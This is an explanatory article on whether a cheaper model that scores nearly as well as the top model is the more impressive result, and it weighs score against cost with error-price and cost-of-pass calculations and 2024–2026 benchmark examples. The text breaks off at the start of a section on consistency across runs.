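# Performance and cost in AI evaluation: when a cheaper, nearly as capable model is the more impressive result

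## What it means for a model to be nearly as good and much cheaper

AI evaluation measures what AI models can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. People usually rank models by their scores. Such a ranking leaves out the cost of running each model through the tasks, which can differ tenfold or more between models with similar scores. Suppose a model reaches about 80 percent of the highest score at a small fraction of the price. Whether it is more impressive than the top scorer, and whether rankings should include cost, depends partly on facts about scores and prices and partly on what "impressive" means.

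The top model on a benchmark is the one with the highest score. A near-top model scores somewhat lower, usually at least 80 percent of the top score.

### Scores, tokens and prices

The simplest score is the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. Evaluators who run each task several times pool the attempts, so a model that succeeds in 216 of 300 runs scores 72 percent. An index averages the scores from several benchmarks into one number. One example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

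Index scores are harder to interpret than the share of tasks a model solves. One component of the Intelligence Index, with 15 percent of the weight, is based largely on comparisons between pairs of finished work products. These comparisons produce a rating like those used in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to the scale of the other components by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An index score of 57 therefore does not mean that a model solved 57 percent of the tasks, and a model with four-fifths of another's score does not necessarily do four-fifths of the work.

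Models are priced by the token, the unit of text they read and write, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Providers publish a list price per million tokens, before discounts, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 for input and $50 for output. Its competitor Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for its leading model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is much cheaper than both. It is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave its price as $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, which makes a million tokens of GPT-6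 Astra's output about 185 times as expensive.

A list price is not yet the cost of getting something done. OpenAI calculates a charge by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by the rate for that category and adding up the results. For one attempt at a task, with discounts left aside, that comes to:

cost of one attempt = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

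The cost per task is the average cost of running a model on each task in a benchmark, including those it fails to solve. Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting it for every model in June 2026, dividing the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks. It measures inference cost, the cost of running a trained model, and excludes what the developer spent on training.

Two models with the same list price can differ in cost per task because they use different numbers of tokens, and a single model can differ from itself. Many recent models work through a problem in text that the user does not see before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the length of that hidden text at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and OpenAI bills them as output. Users control the amount, within limits, through a setting called reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has five levels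 of it, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports the following results for them on the Intelligence Index:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 |

Artificial Analysis found that the model's cost per task ran from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max, even though the list price is the same at every effort level. At low effort, the model kept 75 percent of its best score for 23 percent of the cost, and at medium effort it kept 91 percent with a third of the output tokens. Users can therefore sometimes get nearly as good a result for much less money by lowering the effort setting, without switching models.

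The cost per task also depends on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the same model at max effort at $3.26 per task in early September 2026, on an older version of the index. The later figure is nearly double because Artificial Analysis had since changed many of the tasks, while OpenAI's list price stayed the same. A cost per task describes a model at one setting on one benchmark, and two such figures are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark.

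### Two invented models

Suppose model A solves 90 percent of the tasks on a benchmark at $1.00 per attempt, and model B solves 72 percent at $0.10. B has 80 percent of A's score for 10 percent of its cost. Over 100 tasks, A solves 90 for $100 and B solves 72 for $10, so choosing A means paying $90 more to solve 18 more tasks.

On an average attempt, A might read 50,000 tokens and write 10,000. At list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, input and output would each cost 50 cents. B could read and write twice as much and still cost a tenth as much if its list prices were $0.50 and $2.50. The 72 tasks that B solves may all be among A's 90, or they may include a few that A fails. These costs cover only the price of each attempt, with no discounts for repeated input and no one paid to check the answers.

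One model dominates another when it is at least as good and at least as cheap, and strictly better on at least one of the two. Such cases are easy to judge. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points when Artificial Analysis tested it in September 2026, but cost $3.26 per task against Fable's $7.63, so it dominates Fable on that index and that cost measure. A and B are harder to judge because A is better and B is cheaper, so neither dominates the other.

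### A real pair

*EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on analysing electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The benchmark has 1,072 items in six tasks. Three tasks require a single verdict on a fairly short recording: whether eye movements or muscle activity have contaminated it, whether it is normal or epileptic, and whether the person belongs to a group with Alzheimer's disease, one with frontotemporal dementia or a healthy one. Two tasks use much longer recordings. In one, a model has to find any seizures in up to four hours of recording, and in the other it has to assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of a recording that can last nearly 23 hours. The sixth task consists of multiple-choice questions about EEG.

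Except on those questions, which need no recording, a model has access to ten signal-processing tools but not to the raw waveform. It uses the tools to take measurements, such as the power in a frequency band, and uses the results to choose what to measure next and when to answer. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores, each between 0 and 1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol came first with 0.631. MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, came second with 0.530. Wu and colleagues estimate that the full run cost $723.9 with GPT-5.6-sol and $93.8 with MiniMax-M3, or about 68 cents and 9 cents per item. MiniMax-M3 therefore achieved 84 percent of the top score at 13 percent of the cost. Both figures are close to those of the invented pair.

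MiniMax-M3 cost less to run than GPT-5.6-sol because of its lower prices, which were $0.30 per million input tokens against $5.00, and $1.20 per million output tokens against $30.00. It used more than twice as many tokens, 283 million against 132 million. Nearly all the tokens were input, because each tool result is added to the text that the model reads on every later turn.

These dollar figures are estimates from public token prices. Wu and colleagues priced all input at the full rate and left out the cost of running the tools. They also ran each model only once per item, so small differences in score, such as MiniMax-M3's 0.001 lead over third-placed Qwen3.7-Max, mean little. The estimates also change when prices do. On OpenAI's later price list, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20, so the same run would cost about $570. MiniMax-M3 would then cost about 16 percent as much instead of 13, even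 though neither model had changed.

The 84 percent needs more careful interpretation than the 13 percent, because MiniMax-M3 is nearly as good as GPT-5.6-sol on average but not on the longest tasks. The two models tied at 0.816 on the multiple-choice questions. On seizure detection, GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.549 and MiniMax-M3 scored 0.354. On sleep staging, the cheaper model's 0.229 was less than half of the top model's 0.492, which was itself not a very good score.

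More expensive models did not reliably score higher. Among the 19 models whose prices Wu and colleagues could compare, Claude-Opus-4.6 cost the most, at $2,396.5, and scored 0.463. MiniMax-M3 beat it by a wide margin on price and score.

On more general tests, the difference in price can be even larger. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 points on its index at $0.04 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then available, 56 points at $1.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore achieved 79 percent of the score for about 2 percent of the cost. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, but nobody could use it at the time. A month later, the top models were closer in both score and cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5, at $1.04 per task compared with $2.75.

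### Senses of "more impressive"

People who disagree about A and B may be answering different questions. One of them may be asking which model was harder to achieve technically. The answer could be A if no other model solves the extra 18 tasks at any price, or B if reaching 72 percent with a tenth of the resources took more ingenuity than reaching 90 percent with all of them. Willison was describing an achievement like B's when he called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model". It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and he compared it with models that have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Price is a weaker guide to technical difficulty than size because the provider can change it at will, as the cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's price shows.

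Which model is more useful depends on the buyer. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 on upgrades of existing software. In an upgrade from version 8 to version 25 of the Java Development Kit, Astra scored 93 percent at $8.59 per run and Sonnet scored 76 percent at $1.68, figures similar to those for A and B. When the testers gave both models a set of instructions for this kind of migration, Sonnet rose to 97 percent at $12.71 per run, while Astra stayed at 93 percent and its cost rose to $67.33. Five runs per configuration are too few to settle a four-point difference, but they do show that a 17-point lead can disappear when the set-up changes. The article recommends first deciding what the model must get right and how much failure is tolerable, then comparing the costs of the models that qualify. By that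 rule, some buyers could choose either A or B, but only A would qualify for others.

A model can also be more impressive because it has larger consequences. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* argues that lower prices on the company's smaller models make it economical to use them widely for large-scale document analysis or sorting customer enquiries, which would give B the larger consequences. The article also says that more capable models help OpenAI's technical staff find the next improvements, including ones that lower costs, which is a consequence of having a model like A. OpenAI sells both kinds of model and has an interest in both claims. Both could still be true, since an expensive model could help produce a cheap one that matters more a year later.

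### Three views on how to weigh score and cost

Some evaluators would rank models by capability, measured by score alone, because they think the purpose of a benchmark is to find out what AI can do. They would put A ahead of B, 90 to 72.

Others value B, the cheaper near-top model, more because they care about how much good work a given sum of money buys. They measure this by cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is lower for B.

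The remaining view is that evaluators should publish every model's score and cost side by side and leave the trade-off to whoever is choosing a model. The measure is then the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates, which includes both A and B.

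## The case for ranking models by capability

A ranking by capability puts A ahead of B regardless of the 90-cent difference in cost. One reason to rank this way is that wrong answers usually cost far more than tokens. If that is true, even cost-conscious buyers will mostly want the model with the higher score, so a list sorted by score is a good guide to what to buy.

### The price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, worked this argument out for large language models (LLMs). They put a dollar value on everything the user cares about in a single query:

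loss = cost of the attempt + price of latency × waiting time + price of error (if the answer is wrong)

The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and the price of latency is what the user would pay to wait one minute less. Over many queries, the error term averages out to the price of error multiplied by the error rate. The best model for a job is the one with the lowest average loss.

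A is wrong on 10 percent of tasks and B on 28 percent. If waiting costs nothing and E stands for the price of error, then:

average loss with A = $1.00 + 0.10 × E

average loss with B = $0.10 + 0.28 × E

The two are equal when 0.18 × E = $0.90, so E = $5. Below that price B is the better buy, and above it A is. The same steps work for any two models where the more expensive one makes fewer errors:

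break-even price of error = difference in cost ÷ difference in error rate

| Price of error | Average loss with A | Average loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.01 | $0.13 |
| $1 | $1.10 | $0.38 |
| $5 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $50 | $6.00 | $14.10 |
| $333 | $34.30 | $93.34 |

A buyer can lose much more by wrongly choosing B than by wrongly choosing A. If B would have been better, a buyer who chooses A loses at most 90 cents per task, the most that B can save. Wrongly choosing B loses $8.10 per task if an error costs $50, and about $59 if it costs $333. A buyer who has little idea what errors cost therefore has a reason to lean towards A.

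B's discount also matters less than it seems to. B is already so cheap that making it free would raise the break-even price of an error only from $5 to $5.56. The gap in error rates matters much more. If B solved 89 percent of the tasks instead of 72, an error would have to cost $90 before A was worth buying.

The difference in cost can also include waiting time. If A took three minutes longer than B and the user valued a minute at 50 cents, the difference would grow from $0.90 to $2.40, and the break-even price would rise to about $13.

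The $333 in the last row is Zellinger and Thomson's estimate of the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis. They assumed that the average malpractice payout is about $500,000, that two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, that a doctor is sued once in roughly 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or 1 in 1,500, and $500,000 ÷ 1,500 is $333. Each input is rough, and elsewhere in the paper they allow for anything between $100 and $1,000. The estimate also counts only malpractice payouts, not the harm to patients who never sue, so the true cost is probably higher, which favours A even more.

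On the EEG benchmark from the previous section, GPT-5.6-sol cost about 59 cents more per item than MiniMax-M3 and scored 0.101 higher. If we treat those scores as success rates, which is only roughly right, the break-even cost of an error is about $6. GPT-5.6-sol is the better buy when errors cost more than that, as misreading a patient's recording probably does.

### Experiments with models from 2025

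Zellinger and Thomson tested six models current in June 2025 to find the break-even price in practice. Three were reasoning models, which write out long hidden workings before they answer: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The main test used 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

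Still, the reasoning models were the better buy even when errors cost very little. When waiting is free, the paper puts the threshold at $0.01 per error in its abstract and conclusion, and at $0.20 in its detailed results, which compare the averages of the two groups. An error that only requires someone to redo five minutes of work costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

When waiting costs $10 a minute (a wage of $600 an hour), the threshold rises to $10 according to the introduction but $100 according to the detailed results. This discrepancy matters more, because many ordinary mistakes cost between $10 and $100.

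Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and questions with low-confidence answers go to a stronger model, here always Qwen3 235B. When waiting cost nothing, sending every question straight to Qwen3 generally beat the cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute.

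The one large exception was the cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, which beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios tested, including some in which an error cost $10,000. This was surprising, because Llama 3.1 405B on its own did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. But it was better at judging whether its own answers were right, so it passed more of the questions it would have got wrong on to the second model.

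The exception may be weaker than it looks, since Llama 3.1 405B also marked all the answers in the study. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this could have made its self-assessment look better, but they think the effect was small because the model could see the correct answer when marking. They also evaluated the cascades on only 250 questions. At $10,000 per error, a single extra mistake adds $40 to the average loss, so one or two questions could decide the result at that end of the range.

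They conclude that people who automate meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available. The prices in the study limit how far this applies to a choice like the one between A and B. Qwen3, the strong model in the cascades, had the lowest list price of the six, at $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.88 per million output tokens, and was expensive to run only when it produced a lot of output. The study therefore provides little evidence about a top model whose tokens cost many times as much as its rival's.

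The conclusion also rests on queries that cost between 1 and 10 cents. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort costs $6.24 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about 60 times the upper end of that range. If the difference in cost grew 60-fold and the gap in error rates stayed the same, a threshold of 20 cents would become $12. But those tasks are much longer than a mathematics question, so a failure probably wastes more than $12 of someone's time.

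### When errors are cheap

One obvious reply is that many wrong answers do no damage because someone or something catches them first. Each of these errors costs only what it takes to correct it. If a person can fix each failed task for $3, the average loss is $1.30 with A and $0.94 with B, so B is the better buy. This holds even when checking costs money, as long as the buyer checks every answer from either model, because checking then adds the same amount to both losses.

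Some very difficult work can be checked quickly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Readers would have lost little time on a false proof, since the checkers would have rejected it.

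Few kinds of work have a check as good as that, and one that misses even a few errors can reverse the result. Suppose a person still fixes failed tasks for $3 each, but every error the check misses costs $333, as in the medical estimate. If the check misses 5 percent of errors, the average cost of an error is 0.95 × $3 + 0.05 × $333, or $19.50, and A is a much better buy. B keeps its advantage only if the check misses fewer than about 0.6 percent of errors. So the reply works well for code with thorough tests or for formal proofs, but badly for a medical report that a tired person skims.

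Defenders of the cheaper model can also point out that most work is routine. Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of error of perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine, and at that price B's average loss is about a third of A's. They also exclude popular web applications and jobs that process large numbers of database records from their advice to buy the most powerful model, because they were mainly interested in AI that takes over human tasks.

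Routine work also favours B because models differ less on easy tasks. On Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about EEG, the top model tied with the much cheaper MiniMax-M3. When two models have the same error rate, paying more for one of them isn't justified, however serious the errors are.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a list sorted by score is a good buying guide. The list is still a good guide for work in which errors are expensive and hard to catch, but buyers need to know whether their own work is like that. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best model for a range of prices when the true price is uncertain, and they found that the best model often stays the same over a wide range. Buyers who follow this advice work out their own ranking, which for many of them will not match the order of the scores.

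The alternative that counts cost most directly is cost-of-pass, which *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) introduced. It assumes that repeated attempts eventually produce a correct answer, but Zellinger and Thomson object that a model that fails a question may keep failing it however many times it tries.

### Results with no 80 percent version

That objection matters most for tasks that only the strongest models can do at all. A proof with a gap in it may be worth nothing to someone who needs the theorem, even if the rest is correct. If a cheap model has no chance of completing the task, its low price per attempt is irrelevant.

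A good example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the answer is no. A smooth force can set a fluid at rest spinning in a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without bound within a finite time.

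According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and exchange messages with other copies. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

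Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI has not published a price for the internal model, but at GPT-6 Astra's list price the output alone would cost $6.5 million. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) used the same method to calculate a cost of $15 million for the 300 billion output tokens that the agents used across all the problems they attempted.

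Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was equally all or nothing. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct the day after the proof was released. If one essential step had failed, the rest would not have proved the hypothesis.

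Neither result came from a model the public could buy. OpenAI had not released its system, and Alpöge worked with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). A ranking that required a list price for every entry would have excluded the systems that did the most remarkable work of the autumn. Someone who wants to know what AI can do would regard that as a serious omission.

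Intermediate results can be valuable in research. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents first spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem, the corresponding question for a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them this solution to build on. A weaker system that had solved only the easier problem would still have contributed something. But that problem also had a definite answer, and its solution was useful because it was complete.

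All-or-nothing results do not always cost millions. Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) that language models were solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of tokens. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, counting 63 percent of these as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases.

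Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result, which is cheap for research mathematics. This suggests that on some hard problems a model's capability matters more than the budget.

The weight these examples deserve depends on how common such tasks are. Most people never need a new theorem, and the benchmarks that rank models consist mostly of tasks that several models can already do. An 18-point lead on one of these benchmarks may come entirely from moderately difficult tasks. An evaluator would have to look at individual tasks, not just the average score, to show that a top model can do something no cheaper model can.

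### What the first success shows

Another argument for ranking by capability is that the first model to reach a level shows that the level can be reached. Cheaper models usually follow, sometimes because their developers train them on the first model's output, and they show that the same level can be reached for less money.

How much they learn from it depends on how surprised they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduced the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, from just before Alpöge's announcement. They pointed to about 2035, down from the 2040s as recently as July. Many forecasters do not keep their entries up to date, so Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

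The proof also changed expectations about other problems. Within about a week, the odds on prediction markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction but also thinks 5 percent was too low. Market prices are noisy evidence, and these show only that a first success changed people's minds, not that their forecasts became more accurate.

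A first success can also change what people attempt. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the researcher Noam Brown said the team had not expected the model to solve any of the problems.

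The rumours were inaccurate. OpenAI later learned that they concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. An exaggerated report of success was enough to start a project costing millions. Willison wonders whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists will now lead others to spend that much to publish first.

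The rumours were one cause of the attempt, and OpenAI says that a jump in its new model's performance was another. Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether the company pursued a direction it had learned about from his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before it was public. If Buckmaster's suspicion were right, the example would be weaker, because OpenAI would have learned both that the problem might be solvable and how to attack it.

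### Buying a higher score

The most uncomfortable objection to ranking by capability is that a record may only show how much somebody spent. Cutts (2026), in *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, made this complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, and it applies to ordinary benchmarks too. GPT-6 Astra gains 14 points on the Artificial Analysis index between its lowest and highest reasoning effort, just by writing more. If its developer had offered only the lower settings, the same model would have ranked lower.

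Spending more does not always improve results, however. GPT-6 Astra gains nothing between high and xhigh effort, and Claude-Opus-4.6 cost more than three times as much as the winner of the EEG benchmark but scored well below it. Even with a very large budget, OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the open Millennium problems, though it tried its agents on all of them, including the Riemann hypothesis. The others did not get an equal trial, because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes once that looked most promising.

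The Riemann proof is harder to assess because Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into it, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out. Some evidence suggests that it took more than computing power. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduced, Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof contains new mathematics, however much computing power it used. But an expert chose the approach and deserves part of the credit, which a ranking of models would have to separate from Claude's.

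The cleanest way to test whether the new model or the spending was decisive in the Navier–Stokes proof would be to give GPT-6 Astra the same 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens. If it also found the proof, the spending was probably decisive, and if it failed, the new model probably was. OpenAI's account describes no such run. The comparison costs much less on ordinary benchmarks, where evaluators can give every model the same budget for each task and rank the models by their results. That would still be a ranking by capability, but the order could depend on the budget the evaluators chose.

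## The case for valuing the cheaper near-top model more

People who value B more than A accept that A solves more tasks. But they argue that developers can raise a score simply by spending more, and that most users want as much correct work as their money will buy, which B gives them.

### How retrying matched elaborate agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how misleading a score can be when nobody reports what it cost. They studied agents, systems in which a program calls a language model several times and controls what happens with each answer. They chose three with high published scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run on its code before submitting it. A separate set of tests checks whether the submitted code is correct.

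When code fails the example tests, LDB debugs it, Reflexion writes an explanation of what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared these three agents with much simpler strategies. "Retry" runs the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

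They ran each system five times and averaged the results. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the underlying model, these were:

| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming scored within 0.1 points of LDB at 39 percent of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-4 did in one attempt.

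Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with these simple strategies on HumanEval. Researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that plain retrying might also have produced. This matters even to someone who only wants to find good ideas and doesn't care about money, because a high score alone can't show that the idea worked. Retrying can raise scores a lot. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, went from solving almost no problems to solving over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million.

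HumanEval was an easy benchmark even in 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the elaborate methods may help on harder programming tasks. Their table also compares different ways of using one model, so it doesn't show that spending more can make up for using a weaker model. Another of their results suggests that sometimes it can't. LATS with the weaker GPT-3.5 cost $9.49 and solved 80.4 percent of the problems, well short of what GPT-4 solved in a single attempt for $1.93.

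### Costs for researchers and costs for buyers

Kapoor and colleagues don't think every evaluation should report dollars. They distinguish between evaluating models for science and evaluating them for purchase.

Researchers who want to know whether a new design or a new mix of training data makes models better usually compare models by their number of parameters or by the computing power used to train them. Dollar costs are misleading for this purpose because prices fall over time, and a large company may be able to run the same model more cheaply than a small one.

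These drawbacks are advantages for a buyer, who needs to know that a model's price has halved whether the cause was clever engineering or economies of scale. Technical stand-ins for cost can badly mislead buyers. The French developer Mistral once promoted a model with a chart that measured cost by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. On the chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

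Even a dollar figure can mislead buyers if the benchmark doesn't resemble their own use. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels and presents all the questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared putting the full text into the model with retrieving only the relevant passages. The two methods were about equally accurate, and retrieval cost half as much on NovelQA. But readers tend to ask one question at a time, and a model given the full text then has to process the novel again for each question. In that case, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much as using the full text.

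B's low price is a good reason to buy it but poor evidence of a technical achievement, since a provider can change a price at will.

### What one correct answer costs

For a buyer, the simplest way to combine score and cost is to work out the price of a correct answer. Suppose a model costs c per attempt, succeeds with probability p each time, and keeps trying until it succeeds. Let N be the average number of attempts. There is always a first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start with another N attempts to go on average. So:

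N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

Solving this gives N = 1 ÷ p, and the expected cost of one correct answer is:

cost-of-pass = c ÷ p

A correct answer costs $1.00 ÷ 0.90, or $1.11, with A and $0.10 ÷ 0.72, or $0.14, with B. That makes A eight times as expensive per correct answer, so $100 buys 90 correct answers from A or 720 from B. The real pair from the EEG benchmark gives a similar result. If we again treat the scores as success rates, a correct answer costs about $1.07 with GPT-5.6-sol and $0.17 with MiniMax-M3.

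This is B's best result, but cost-of-pass penalises failure very lightly. B would tie with A even if it solved only 9 percent of the tasks, because its attempts cost a tenth as much. Few people would consider a model that fails 91 percent of the time equal to one that fails 10 percent of the time.

Zellinger and Thomson's objection to retries also applies here, because a success rate measured across many questions is a poor guide to repeated attempts at one of them. Suppose B always solves the same 72 tasks out of 100 and never the other 28. Its correct answers still cost 14 cents each, because 72 of them cost $10, but retrying will never solve the other 28. Anyone who needs all 100 finished has to find another way to solve those, though someone with an endless supply of tasks may not mind.

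### Ten models and a human expert

*Cost-of-Pass*, by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues at Stanford University, addresses much of this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question. The paper tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025: three lightweight models costing less than $1 per million tokens, three large general models, and four reasoning models.

The six datasets ranged from two-digit addition to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. The other four covered primary-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions designed to reveal social bias. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 128 questions per dataset.

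A model that never solves a question has an infinite cost-of-pass for it. Erol and colleagues assumed that the user could instead hire an expert who is always right. From typical wages and working times, they estimated the expert's fee at 2 cents for an addition, $3.50 for a GSM8K problem, $20 for an AIME problem and $58 for a graduate-level science question. For each question, the user pays the model's cost-of-pass or the expert's fee, whichever is lower. The paper's main figures are averages of these payments.

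The table gives these averages for four of the models. It also gives what a correct AIME answer would cost without the expert, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the average success rate.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | AIME without expert | AIME with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (lightweight) | $0.00005 | $0.19 | $0.002 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o (large) | $0.002 | $0.17 | $0.07 | $14.01 |
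| o3-mini (reasoning) | $0.001 | $0.11 | $0.03 | $2.03 |
| o1 (reasoning) | $0.02 | $0.22 | $0.72 | $2.85 |

The cheapest model is easily the best value for addition. Even Llama-3.1-8B was right 89 percent of the time, so paying about 400 times as much for o1 would have gained almost nothing. Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are the most economical for basic quantitative tasks. GSM8K fits that conclusion less well, because o3-mini had the lowest cost there. But when the user could choose the cheapest suitable model for each GSM8K question, leaving out the lightweight models would have roughly doubled the average cost.

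Including the expert's fee reverses the cost comparison on AIME. Without the fee, Llama-3.1-8B looks more than ten times cheaper than o3-mini, although it solved only 12.5 percent of the problems and o3-mini solved 77 percent. With the fee, Llama-3.1-8B costs more than seven times as much, probably because it left more problems for the expert, whose $20 fee far outweighs the price of tokens. AIME has 30 problems a year, and Llama-3.1-8B's cost of $15.33 per problem is exactly that of 23 expert answers spread over 30 problems. It therefore seems that Llama-3.1-8B failed 23 problems on all eight attempts and o3-mini failed only three.

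The cheapest model is therefore not always the most economical, even by the measure its defenders prefer. A failure counts for more when the person who steps in is paid more. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, which cut the AIME fee to $4.55, the results shifted slightly towards the lightweight models.

B has the same weakness. It was the better buy when a person could fix each failed task for $3, but if each fix costs $20, the average cost per task is $3.00 with A and $5.70 with B.

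### Getting it right every time

Cost-of-pass measures the cost of a single success, but a company that runs the same task every day needs a model that succeeds consistently. Two benchmarks from 2026 account for this by running each task several times and dividing the total cost by the number of tasks the model solved every time.

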